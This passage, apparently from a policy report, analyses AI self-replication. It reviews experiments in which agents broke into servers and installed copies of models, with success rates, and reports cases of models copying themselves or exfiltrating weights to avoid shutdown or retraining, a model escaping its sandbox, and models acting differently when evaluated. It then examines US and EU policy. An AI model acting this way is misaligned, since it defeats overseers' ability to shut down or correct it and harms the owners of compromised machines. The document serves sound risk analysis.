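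In other experiments, models copied themselves, or tried to, without being told to when they had a more direct reason. Pan and colleagues report cases in which a model working on an unrelated task learned that people intended to shut it down and copied itself elsewhere. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus tried to exfiltrate its own weights in 35–80% of trials after being fine-tuned on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that fine-tuning, the rate was 0.5%.

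AISI, by contrast, has tested more than 30 leading systems and seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously. These findings are compatible if models copy themselves mainly when a situation gives them a reason to, but they don't show how often such situations arise in ordinary use. It is also uncertain how far behaviour in tests carries over to ordinary use. AISI found no signs of deliberate underperformance in 2,700 transcripts, but in a few cases a model noticed it was being evaluated and acted differently.

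### Breaking in first

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether agents could break into a target before copying a model to it, a step that Pan had left out. The agents started with no access to the target. The team ran over 1,000 experiments using 22 versions of a prompt that told the agent to compromise a server and install a full copy of a model there, along with the software that lets the model act as an agent. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

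For the open-weight models, one agent broke in and then started a second agent to do the copying, so that neither would run out of context, the amount of text a model can work with at once. The Claude and GPT models did both steps in one session. They copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B because their own weights stay on company servers.

The table gives the counts from Air and colleagues for the first target. The last column includes refusals as failures.

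| Model | Weights copied | All runs | Runs without refusal | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 124 | 47 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 26 | 25 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 31 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 48 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 36 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
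| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 37 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 36 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 47 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 127 | 85 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 36 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

Excluding refusals more than doubles the success rate for Qwen3.5-122B and GPT-5.4. This higher rate is the fairer figure for an open-weight model, because users can train the refusals away. When a model is closed, its developer controls the safeguards, so the rate across all runs is more informative about the product as sold.

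The Claude and GPT results are not strictly self-replication, because the model that did the work was not the one copied to the target. Air and colleagues include them to estimate what open-weight models may achieve as they approach the current frontier. The rate rose from 6% for Opus 4 to 81% for Opus 4.6 in nine months. If open-weight models follow closed ones with a delay, models that anyone can download would eventually reach rates like Opus 4.6's.

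The samples in the table are too small to show that the 27-billion-parameter Qwen is a better replicator than the 122-billion-parameter one, despite its higher success rate. The true rate could plausibly lie between 22% and 47% for the smaller model and between 10% and 33% for the larger, and the two used different agent software. The result does show that a model running on a single A100 GPU can complete the whole process, at least against an easy target.

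On these targets, Claude Opus 4.6 improved on Claude Opus 4 almost entirely in installing the model, which is ordinary system administration, rather than in hacking. Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 runs, but it copied the weights to it in only eight and got a working copy in two. Opus 4.6 copied the weights in 35 of its 36 runs. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control in 30 of 47 runs, but in half of those it never started the second agent.

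Air and colleagues attribute most later failures to full context windows and transfer timeouts "rather than capability limits". The distinction matters less than it seems, because an agent that loses its place in a long task still has a limitation of a kind. But someone could reduce that limitation by improving the software around the model, without a better model.

### Copies that make copies

To become a lasting problem, a copy must be able to make further copies. Air and colleagues saved the state of machines that an agent had taken over, then used those machines to attack new targets. With Qwen3.5-122B, the second step succeeded in 10 of 114 runs (9%). The third succeeded in 6 of 94 (6%), excluding 327 refusals. If each copy had only one attempt, all three steps would succeed about once in a thousand tries.

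An agent that fails could try again. At a success rate of 9%, a copy would need to try about 11 suitable targets, on average, to replicate once, and it would have to do so before the owner of its machine removed it. The growth of a population depends more on whether copies could find that many targets than on whether the success rate is 9% or 19%.

The researchers also ran a chain with no saved states and no human help after the first prompt. Qwen3.6-27B started on a rented machine in Canada and copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, each with a different weakness. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped it, though the last copy was working and could have continued. They describe only one such chain, so the test shows that the process can run to completion across the public internet but not how often it would.

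The conditions favoured the agents. Each target had a single deliberate, easily exploited weakness and none of the defences that a company would normally install. Login details were kept where real web applications rarely keep them. The researchers also supplied each target's address and a GPU able to run the model, so the agents never had to search for suitable machines.

Jamieson O'Reilly, the security specialist who also questioned the test environment, raised another objection in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He argued that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for each new host would be very noticeable, so a skilled intruder would avoid it. This is a good objection when applied to an ordinary office network, but it is weaker for the machines a replicating model would need, because servers built to run AI routinely transfer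 large models. Transfers of smaller models would also be harder to notice.

Some test conditions made replication harder for the agents. Air and colleagues did not fine-tune any model for replication or optimise the software for a particular open-weight model, though somebody building a worm would probably do both.

Anthropic has since tested self-replication on much simpler targets, internet-connected household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that the company described these tests on 12 October 2026. Models with under 30 billion parameters could carry out many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, completed it in simplified tests that left out some security steps, as did stronger models.

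Anthropic expected small models to manage this by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. It expected small replicators that carry their own weights slightly later, and only those would be self-replicating in the sense used here. In ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), the company says such a replicator would be "challenging to shut down". The forecast is an extrapolation, and the tests are hard to compare with Palisade's because these accounts give no success rates. But the tests do address the shortage of suitable hardware, which is one of the better reasons for doubting that Palisade's results would carry over. Household devices are plentiful and poorly secured, although Anthropic thought replication on them would probably be slow.

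### The claims of 2024 in the light of this evidence

NTIA's endnote 7 had been based on the views that AI systems lacked the capabilities, permissions and resources needed to cause harm by escaping control, and that they could not perform complex or open-ended tasks.

Some of the capability the agency thought was missing may already have existed when its report came out. Pan and colleagues infer from the release dates of the models they tested that some may have been able to copy themselves as early as June 2024, a month before the report. Nobody had demonstrated this at the time, so the agency's statement about known capabilities was not false. But the case shows that such a judgement can quickly go out of date without any new model, once someone builds suitable software around existing models and asks them to copy themselves.

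By May 2026, open-weight models could break into a badly defended server and install themselves on it. None of these studies showed an agent that finds its own targets, pays for its own computing power and keeps its copies running while people try to remove them. In summer 2025, AISI found that models were weakest at the later stages of replication. The models that did best in Palisade's tests are newer, so models have probably become better at installing copies since then, but there is much less evidence about whether they can keep those copies running.

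The claim about complex tasks has held up less well. Researchers now measure this ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. According to AISI, the best models in late 2023 almost never completed software tasks that would take a person an hour or more, but by mid-2025 they did so over 40% of the time. The length of cyber tasks that models could complete half the time grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025.

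The agents in NTIA's sources were struggling to book flights, but progress has sped up since. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months, which is not quite a tripling in a year. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, which is nearly a sixfold increase in a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than that trend predicted, and the institute could not yet tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. METR's measurements, as Air and colleagues summarise them, also suggest a doubling about every four months.

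These studies measure performance on complex tasks more than on open-ended ones. AISI's software tasks have a clear goal and a way to tell when the agent has reached it. Even Palisade's chain was the same assignment repeated on different machines. An agent trying to survive for a month would have to decide what to do next, often without knowing whether its last decision had worked. The ability to complete long tasks probably helps with that, but the studies do not measure how much.

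All these experiments depended on permissions that the researchers granted. Palisade ran its Qwen agents on publicly available software, in a mode that lets agents execute commands without asking for approval, and any user can choose the same setting. There is some evidence that people are also giving agents more freedom in ordinary use. AISI examined over 1,000 public tools that connect AI systems to financial services, and found that between December 2024 and July 2025 a growing share of new tools let agents carry out transactions as well as read data.

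An agent may also obtain access that nobody gave it. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a preview version of Claude Mythos had escaped from a sandbox, a closed testing environment, during an evaluation. According to Futurism, the company said the model had gained access to the internet and sent a message to a researcher's phone. Futurism regarded the announcement as partly hype, and the account comes from the developer itself. If it is accurate, limits on what an agent may do protect less than NTIA assumed.

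The Mythos incident showed that a leading closed model could find and exploit real weaknesses in the system that contained it, which is one of the skills self-replication would require. Air and colleagues note that the incident involved no transfer of weights and no copying, so it was not a case of self-replication. Anthropic had also declined to release Mythos to the public. An open-weight model with the same skill would run in whatever environment its users had set up, and many of them would not have built a sandbox.

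## The US report's test for restricting release, applied to self-replication

NTIA based its approach on marginal risk, the risk that publishing a model's weights adds to that from closed models, other technologies and already published weights. Proof that an open-weight model could copy itself would therefore not have been enough to justify restricting its release. It is fairly easy to show that publishing weights adds to the risk of self-replication compared with keeping them closed. It is harder to show that a self-replicating model is worse than ordinary malware, or that the next open-weight model would add much risk beyond that from models people can already download.

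### Where the idea of marginal risk came from

The idea came from academic work on misuse. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, traces it to a policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and others, who urged readers to compare open models with closed ones or with existing technology. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) then turned the idea into a six-step method. An analyst names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, and describes the existing risk and the existing defences. The analyst then shows what open models add, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete.

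Their definition of marginal risk covers only "intentional misuse". In a footnote, they say they do not consider the "speculative AI takeover scenarios" through which some people expect open models to contribute to existential risk. They also acknowledge that the method cannot capture unforeseen risks and does not weigh the risk of a release against its benefits.

A worm launched deliberately would fit the method well, since it has an attacker, a technique and existing defences to compare it with. Kapoor and colleagues note that malware needs a separate analysis from the one they give for automated searches for software flaws. An agent that replicates unasked fits less well, because there is no malicious actor to describe in the method's first step.

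NTIA cited the paper and reported that commenters generally supported this kind of analysis. Supporters included Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and GitHub. Several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, though they wrote in a personal capacity. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also endorsed the comparison, even though it had warned NTIA about biological design tools with public weights.

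The agency set three conditions, and a risk counts as marginal only if it meets all of them:

- It is greater for open-weight models than for closed ones.
- It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technology, including search engines and AI models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
- It comes from future open-weight models, over and above those that developers have already published.

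Kapoor and colleagues had allowed for "other relevant reference points", and NTIA's comparison with already published weights is one. NTIA considered this comparison most relevant to policies that restrict weights, because such policies have little effect on models people already have.

NTIA wanted to avoid treating open models more strictly than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It added that publishing an unsafe model is not wise just because equally unsafe ones already exist. That is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the last condition, under which the new model would add no marginal risk.

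### Compared with closed models

An agent running on public weights does not need to steal them before it can replicate, and the model's developer cannot shut the agent down or stop people from removing the model's refusals. These are strong reasons to think self-replication meets the first condition.

The best counterargument is that closed models are better at the task. In Palisade's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 installed a working copy of Qwen in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse, compared with 33% for the best open-weight model. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since users can bypass their safeguards too. A criminal could therefore use a closed agent to spread an open-weight model.

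But that plan depends on having an open-weight model to copy. The copies would be no more capable than Qwen, and would keep running after Anthropic closed the criminal's account. Publishing the weights makes such an outbreak hard to end, so self-replication meets this condition.

### Compared with ordinary malware and small models

Computer worms have copied themselves for decades without AI. A typical worm carries a fixed set of attacks and stops spreading once owners fix the flaws it exploits. By contrast, the agents in Palisade's chain exploited a different weakness on each new machine. Air and colleagues expect that AI worms could also find flaws in unfamiliar systems and adapt while defenders respond.

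That flexibility requires much more storage and computing power. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes and need two data-centre GPUs, while an ordinary worm can be tiny and run on almost any computer. NTIA had raised a similar doubt about AI-assisted cyberattacks in general, noting that free hacking tools such as Metasploit were already easy to get and that attackers might not think it worthwhile to replace methods that worked.

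An attacker who only wants to infect as many machines as possible would probably still do better with an ordinary worm. An AI agent should have the advantage on well-maintained networks, where fixed attacks fail, but Palisade did not test one on such networks. Self-replicating models are therefore plausibly more dangerous than existing malware, but there is little evidence of this yet.

All the models that replicated in Palisade's tests have more than 10 billion parameters. If an 8-billion-parameter model could do the same, the risk would exist on both sides of NTIA's size limit. Because the agency's wording compares large models with small ones, the risk might then no longer count as marginal, even though small models could spread most easily. NTIA avoided this problem for biological design tools by saying that sufficiently capable ones "of any scale" belonged in the discussion. It could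 have made the same exception for self-replication.

### Compared with weights already published

Newer models are better at the task, which is the main reason to think future releases would add risk. Qwen3.5-35B gained full control of the target server in 9 of 25 runs without refusals, and its successor, with the same number of parameters, did so in 25 of 31. The successor also produced four working copies, compared with none for the older model. Chance could explain the difference in copies, but it is unlikely to explain such a large improvement in gaining control of the server.

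However, people can already download models that can replicate themselves. Blocking the next one would leave Qwen3.6-27B in circulation, so a ban would help only if the new model were substantially better. A US ban would also have had little effect on the Qwen models, which come from the Chinese company Alibaba. NTIA acknowledged that the risks would persist regardless of US policy if other countries did not restrict weights.

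A modest improvement may count as "substantially" better when the danger is self-replication. For most dangers, a slightly more capable model is slightly more dangerous, but a population of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one other, on average, before somebody removes it. Suppose each copy can try five suitable targets in that time. At Qwen3.5-122B's success rate of 19%, it makes an average of 0.95 new copies and the population slowly dies out. At Qwen3.6-27B's 33%, it makes 1.65 and the population grows. The five targets are invented and the success rates come from easy tests, but the example shows how a modest improvement could matter a great deal.

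The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises a broader criticism of marginal risk, that small increases can add up. If a public model replicates in 10% of attempts and each new release raises the rate by five percentage points, no single release looks alarming compared with the one before it. But the third release brings the rate to 25%, which is enough for the population to grow in the example above.

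Defenders of the test can reply that the latest public model is the right baseline because a decision about one release affects only that release. That is true of a single decision, but for a policy on a series of releases, it would make more sense to compare each model with what was public on a fixed date. MIRI's stricter standard, which requires confidence that a release will do no significant harm, has no moving baseline, but it would also block models that add nothing to existing risks.

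### Why NTIA chose monitoring

NTIA admitted that its conditions were hard to apply. Most research examines models that developers have already released, which gives a baseline but cannot show what a future release will add. The agency warned that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions "might arise only after" the models had been released. This is roughly what happened with self-replication, since Pan and colleagues at Fudan and the Palisade team both tested open-weight models that were already available, too late for their results to inform the release of those models.

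The agency considered three policies: restricting weights, monitoring the risks, and accepting or promoting openness. It recommended against restricting weights for now, because the evidence was insufficient and a ban would make it harder for researchers to gather more. It also wanted to keep the option of restricting some future classes of model.

NTIA wanted the government to gather evidence before developers publish a model's weights, by testing closed models as an early warning and setting criteria for which models should be tested before release.

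The agency also proposed that the government keep a portfolio of possible risks, "including unlikely risks". Each risk would have one or more indicators, each with a threshold, and a set of possible responses. If an indicator reached its threshold, officials would consider acting. NTIA reserved restrictions for cases where the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits.

NTIA considered a range of responses besides a ban. The government could require staged release, limit public access to hosted services, or tell model-sharing sites to remove the weights. It could also leave the weights unrestricted and protect the systems that a model might harm. NTIA conceded that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

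Calling loss of control "speculative" gave NTIA a reason to leave the risk out of its analysis, but not out of the portfolio, which was supposed to include unlikely risks. The agency never made this connection, and its only worked example was about weapons.

### A monitoring template for self-replication

NTIA's weapons template has two indicators. The first is how much training a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help, from a specialised doctorate down to none. The second is how easily that person can get the materials, from heavily regulated suppliers to a local shop. The indicators form a grid of 16 combinations, each with one or more possible responses. If someone with a specialised master's degree could make the weapon with materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions, the government would consider restricting either the models or the materials. If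 the same person needed a heavily regulated supplier, the government would do nothing. NTIA presented the grid as an illustration of the method and left the real thresholds to experts.

The grid below is this reference's own illustration, not NTIA's, of how the method applies to self-replication. One indicator is the end-to-end success rate, the share of runs without refusals in which the agent produces a working copy. The other is how realistic the hardware and defences were. "Normal defences" means the monitoring and updates an ordinary company would have. Each response includes the milder ones before it.

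| Test conditions | No success in 50 runs | Success in up to half of runs | Success in more than half of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre GPUs, no defences | Keep testing | Help owners of GPU servers to detect copies | Require tests before developers publish similar models |
| Consumer hardware or normal defences, but not both | Keep testing | Require tests before developers publish similar models | Consider delaying release |
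| Consumer hardware and normal defences | Keep testing | Consider delaying release | Consider restricting release |

Claude Opus 4.6 belongs in the top right-hand cell because it succeeded in 81% of runs against undefended servers with data-centre GPUs. It is a closed model, so its result is an early warning, and the response is to test open-weight models of similar ability before release. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of runs under similar conditions, so it belongs one cell to the left. None of Palisade's results would lead a government to consider delaying or restricting a release.

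That conclusion could change even without a better model. Air and colleagues note that both of the smaller Qwen 3.6 models can fit on a high-end consumer GPU, although the team ran them on a data-centre GPU. If someone got the same 33% on consumer hardware, the result would move down a row and require tests before release.

The thresholds are judgements, and sampling error could matter as much as the choice of threshold. If the threshold were 30% instead of 50%, Qwen3.6-27B's measured success rate would be just above it, but 48 runs are too few to show that its true rate is too. Even a model that failed 50 times in a row could still have a true success rate of about 7%. The grid also leaves out how much harm the copies could do and how long they would survive. An official would want to know both before restricting release, as Barnett's warning about harmless replicators suggests.

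### How much time closed models give policymakers

Using closed models as an early warning works only if there is time to act between leading closed models gaining a capability and open-weight models gaining it. NTIA called this period the "policymaking runway."

Commenters in 2024 disagreed about the length of the gap. The Center for AI Policy estimated a year and a half, and Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, thought the gap had shrunk from about 28 months at the time of GPT-2 to eight or ten months. Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI doubted that anyone could give a reliable general figure, and EleutherAI pointed out that open models depend on funding that a few wealthy backers could withdraw.

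Palisade's results allow a rough calculation for self-replication. The table compares the first closed model and the first open-weight model, among those tested, to reach a given success rate. The closed models' release dates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

| Success rate reached | Closed model | Open-weight model | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B, about 25 February 2026 | 9 months |
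| 16% | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B, about 25 February 2026 | 3 months |
| 33% | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Qwen3.6-27B, between 31 March and 7 May 2026 | 2–3 months |
| 81% | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | None by 7 May 2026 | More than 3 months |

The open-weight dates are approximate. The February date is for the release of a hosted model from the same Qwen 3.5 family. The range for Qwen3.6-27B runs from the release of Qwen 3.6 Plus, from the same family, to the publication of Palisade's paper.

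Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the leading closed models in general ability by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It measured the lag for each day by taking the best open-weight model available and finding the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The lag grew to six months if the open model had to score higher outright. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

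The gap seems wider for hacking. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, in an entry from October 2026, gives six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index. Most of the self-replication figures are shorter, so open-weight models might catch up faster on replication than on hacking alone.

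The data are too limited to support that. Opus 4.5 succeeded in six of 37 runs, so its true rate could plausibly be between 8% and 31%. The range for Qwen3.5-122B is almost the same, so the results don't show which model is better. Palisade also tested only one family of open-weight models and two of closed ones. An older, untested open-weight model might have reached 6% well before February 2026, which would shorten the nine-month figure, and an older closed model might have reached 33% before Opus 4.6, which would lengthen the runway at that level.

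In the tests, Qwen3.6-27B also had a smaller file to move than the closed models and, unlike them, could hand the copying to a second agent. Both differences made a timeout or a full context less likely, so the setup may have made Qwen3.6-27B look closer to the closed models than it was.

General measures of the lag also have weaknesses. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and developers of closed models do not always release their best ones. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The newsletter Interconnects puts the gap at roughly three to seven months on Epoch's index, but objects that such comparisons use very simple agent software instead of the coding tools that developers train their models for.

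Even if open-weight models trail by four to seven months, as the longer estimates suggest, one of them should have matched Opus 4.6 at replication between June and September 2026. Palisade published its results for Opus 4.6 three months after the model's release, so a government that waited for them would have had between one and four months left. NTIA took about five months from opening its consultation to publishing its report. To act in time, a government would have to agree on its thresholds and responses beforehand, as NTIA recommended for its portfolio.

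Open-weight models can already manage the easiest form of self-replication, copying themselves to undefended servers with suitable GPUs. There is still time before they can replicate on ordinary hardware, against normal defences, or without being given the target's address, but nobody can measure how much until researchers run those harder tests on closed models.

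## How self-replication entered EU law

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, mentions self-replication in a recital, one of the numbered paragraphs that explain a law's purpose before its articles begin. Recitals impose no duties. The Act came into force in the same week that NTIA published its report, which dealt with self-replication in an endnote. The EU's Code of Practice, written by independent experts, later gave the idea more practical effect by naming self-replication as a source of loss of control, one of four risks that every signatory must assess.

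### A phrase from the G7

*Recital 110*, which appears in full on the European Commission's page, states that "international approaches" have identified a need to pay attention to certain risks. These include models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating'", or training other models. Others are weapons, cyberattacks, bias, disinformation, and an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting an entire city.

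The recital's words on self-replication almost exactly match a line in the Hiroshima code of conduct, voluntary guidelines for developers of advanced AI that the G7 published on 30 October 2023. The recital's phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" matches the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU agreed at a British summit two days later.

These borrowings help to date the passage. The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers almost certainly added the passage in the last stage of negotiations, between November 2023 and 2 February 2024, when the member states' ambassadors approved the compromise text.

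The passage therefore rests more on diplomatic agreement than on experimental evidence, which was still thin and came from work such as METR's early tests of agents. The United States had joined the same agreement as a G7 member, nine months before NTIA called the risk speculative. A government can consistently consider a risk speculative and still worth attention, but NTIA did not follow up on this one as the EU did.

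Lawmakers also wrote in Recital 110 that systemic risks depend on a model's autonomy, its access to tools, how the developer releases it, and whether users can remove its guardrails. NTIA had raised much the same points about open models in endnote 7. Neither text explains how these factors interact with self-replication, for instance whether a model that can copy itself is more dangerous once anyone can download it.

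### What a recital can and cannot do

The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a recital has no binding force and cannot justify departing from a law's actual provisions. Courts and regulators use recitals to interpret ambiguous articles. Recital 110 therefore cannot require a developer to test for self-replication or stop anyone from publishing a model.

The recital that mentions self-replication can, however, affect what the articles mean. The binding duty is in Article 55(1), which the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) quotes. Providers of the most capable models must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". Article 55 does not list those risks. If a provider argued that self-replication was too remote to count as a possible risk or source, the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these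 models, could reply that lawmakers had mentioned it by name.

That reply would carry some weight, but a mention in Recital 110 was evidently not enough to make assessing a risk compulsory. The recital also mentions discrimination and harm to privacy, yet the Center for Democracy & Technology complains in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the drafters left both off the list of risks every signatory had to assess.

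The recital also leaves unclear whether self-replication is a systemic risk or a source of one. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reads it as listing "self-replication capabilities" among the sources, alongside autonomy and access to tools. But the recital's wording, "risks from models of making copies of themselves", treats copying as a risk in itself. The difference matters for compliance because a provider has to assess a systemic risk in its own right, whereas a source matters only because of the risk it might lead to.

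### Which risks and models the Act covers

Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the businesses that build on a model and their customers.

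Self-replication fits parts of this definition well. The harm only has to be foreseeable, not to have happened already, and few risks spread at scale as literally as a model that copies itself. Self-replication fits less well with the requirement that the risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities. If a model well behind the frontier can copy itself to an unprotected server, as Qwen3.6-27B did in Palisade's tests, a provider could argue that the risk is no longer specific to the most capable models. NTIA's comparison with small models had the same weakness. In *Fitting "Systemic Risks" into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, the legal researcher Karathanasis argues more generally that terms such as "high-impact" and "significant impact" could cause confusion about where a risk comes from and how far its effects extend.

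The Act's systemic-risk duties apply only to models that qualify by one of two routes, which activeMind.legal's *Article 51* reproduces. A model qualifies if suitable tools and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities. It also qualifies if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a provider can contest the classification by showing that its model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk.

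When the Commission designates a model itself, it uses the criteria in Annex XIII. As adopted in 2024, these include the number of parameters, the training data and computation, the number of users, and the results of capability tests. The entry on capability tests covers the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and the tools the model can access. The annex does not list self-replication. The Commission could still treat a replication test as evidence of autonomy, but the ability to self-replicate does not by itself bring a model under these rules.

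A rough calculation shows how a self-replicating model could escape them. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, the small unit of text that models process. A model with 27 billion parameters would therefore need about 62 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 27 billion) ≈ 62 trillion

Alibaba reported training its earlier Qwen 3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. If it used a similar amount for Qwen3.6-27B, that model falls below the threshold. Like NTIA's size floor, the threshold can exclude the models that could spread most easily. The Commission could still designate such a model, but only if it found that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the leading models.

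### From the first draft to the final Code

The Act left the details to a voluntary Code of Practice. The AI Office selected independent experts to chair the groups that wrote it, and they published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) set out the final rules on safety and security in July 2025. Self-replication appears in all four versions, but its position changed.

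| Version | The risk it relates to | Where self-replication appears | What signatories had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Loss of control, one of six risks | List of dangerous capabilities | Map capabilities that could lead to a listed risk |
| December 2024 | Loss of human oversight, one of five risks | List of capabilities | Consider it when analysing risks |
| March 2025 | Loss of control, one of four risks | Definition of the risk and list of capabilities | Assess the risk, which "includes" related capabilities |
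| July 2025 | Loss of control, one of four risks | Definition of the risk and list of capabilities | Assess the risk, which "may emerge from" self-replication |

In the first draft, the drafters defined loss of control in one line as issues related to the inability to control powerful autonomous models. They listed self-replication separately, under "dangerous model capabilities", in the same entry as self-improvement and the ability to train other models. They also included an autonomous AI agent among the actors that might drive a risk, which allowed for a threat that the marginal-risk method of Kapoor and colleagues excludes.

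The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* removed the word "dangerous" a month later, explaining that capabilities "are not risks in themselves" but that providers should consider them when analysing risks. This makes sense for self-replication. An agent that manages computers routinely installs software on new servers, and this becomes a problem when nobody wanted the copy or nobody can remove it.

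They also renamed the risk "loss of human oversight" and gave examples: evading oversight, a tendency to deceive, and automated AI research. Self-replication was not among them. Signatories still had to consider self-replication, but only as one item on a long list covering every kind of systemic risk.

This draft also shows that the drafters chose the risks by asking whether each was fast-moving, irreversible or likely to cascade, whether major international frameworks recognised it, and whether providers could assess it. They named the Hiroshima code first among these frameworks, so the G7's list influenced the Code of Practice directly as well as through the recital. None of the criteria required evidence that the harm had already occurred.

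The largest change came in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which restored the name "loss of control" because stakeholders had found it clearer, and added self-replication to the definition. The risk now "includes" capabilities and propensities related to autonomy, self-replication and deception, among other things. The glossary explained that "including" introduces the minimum that a term requires. On that reading, a signatory could hardly claim to have assessed loss of control without looking at self-replication. Signatories also had to write at least one scenario for each risk and identify its sources, considering at least those on the draft's own list, which also included self-replication.

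### The final definition

Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as risks from humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify ...". They add that such risks "may emerge from" sources including misalignment, self-replication, deception and power-seeking.

The final definition is broader than the third draft in one respect. It does not mention scale or harm, whereas the draft covered only a loss of control that might lead to large-scale threats or to other systemic risks. But the final definition is looser about sources, because "may emerge from" introduces possible sources, while the draft's "includes" set a minimum list. This change in wording looks deliberate, or at least specific to this risk, because the final definitions of the other three risks all still contain the phrase "This includes".

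A provider could therefore argue that it had assessed loss of control by studying deception and power-seeking, without testing self-replication. The argument is weak, because signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, and self-replication also appears in the Code's general list of capabilities that may give rise to systemic risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), which compares existing AI tests with this list, says the listed capabilities and propensities "must be evaluated". That goes further than the Code, which calls them "potential" sources of systemic risk. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), the commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, says that many of the most important provisions in the EU's rules have more than one reasonable interpretation.

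The words "shut down a model" are also hard to apply when the weights are public, because nobody can shut down every downloaded copy. Read literally, the definition would make every open-weight release a loss of control. The drafters can hardly have meant this, since they praised the contribution of open-source models in all three drafts. More plausibly, the definition means that people lose control when they can no longer stop copies already running. By that standard, a hosting company that can delete its copy of Qwen still has control, while the owner of a hacked server who cannot find the copy on it does not.

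The definition fits deliberate worms less well. The third draft included a sentence noting that loss of control could result from "intentional modifications" or attempts to bypass safeguards, but the final text omits it. Someone who launches a worm may not want to stop it, while everyone else cannot. A provider could assess this case as loss of control or as cyber offence, which covers large-scale attacks and the ability to scale them up. It would be a mistake to leave the case out of both categories because it doesn't fit either exactly.

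The Code also uses a separate term, "(self-)exfiltration", for weights leaving secure storage, whether the model or an intruder moves them. Published weights are no longer in secure storage, so a public model that copied itself from one server to another would not meet this definition. Self-replication is therefore the more useful concept for open-weight models.

### What counts as enough evidence

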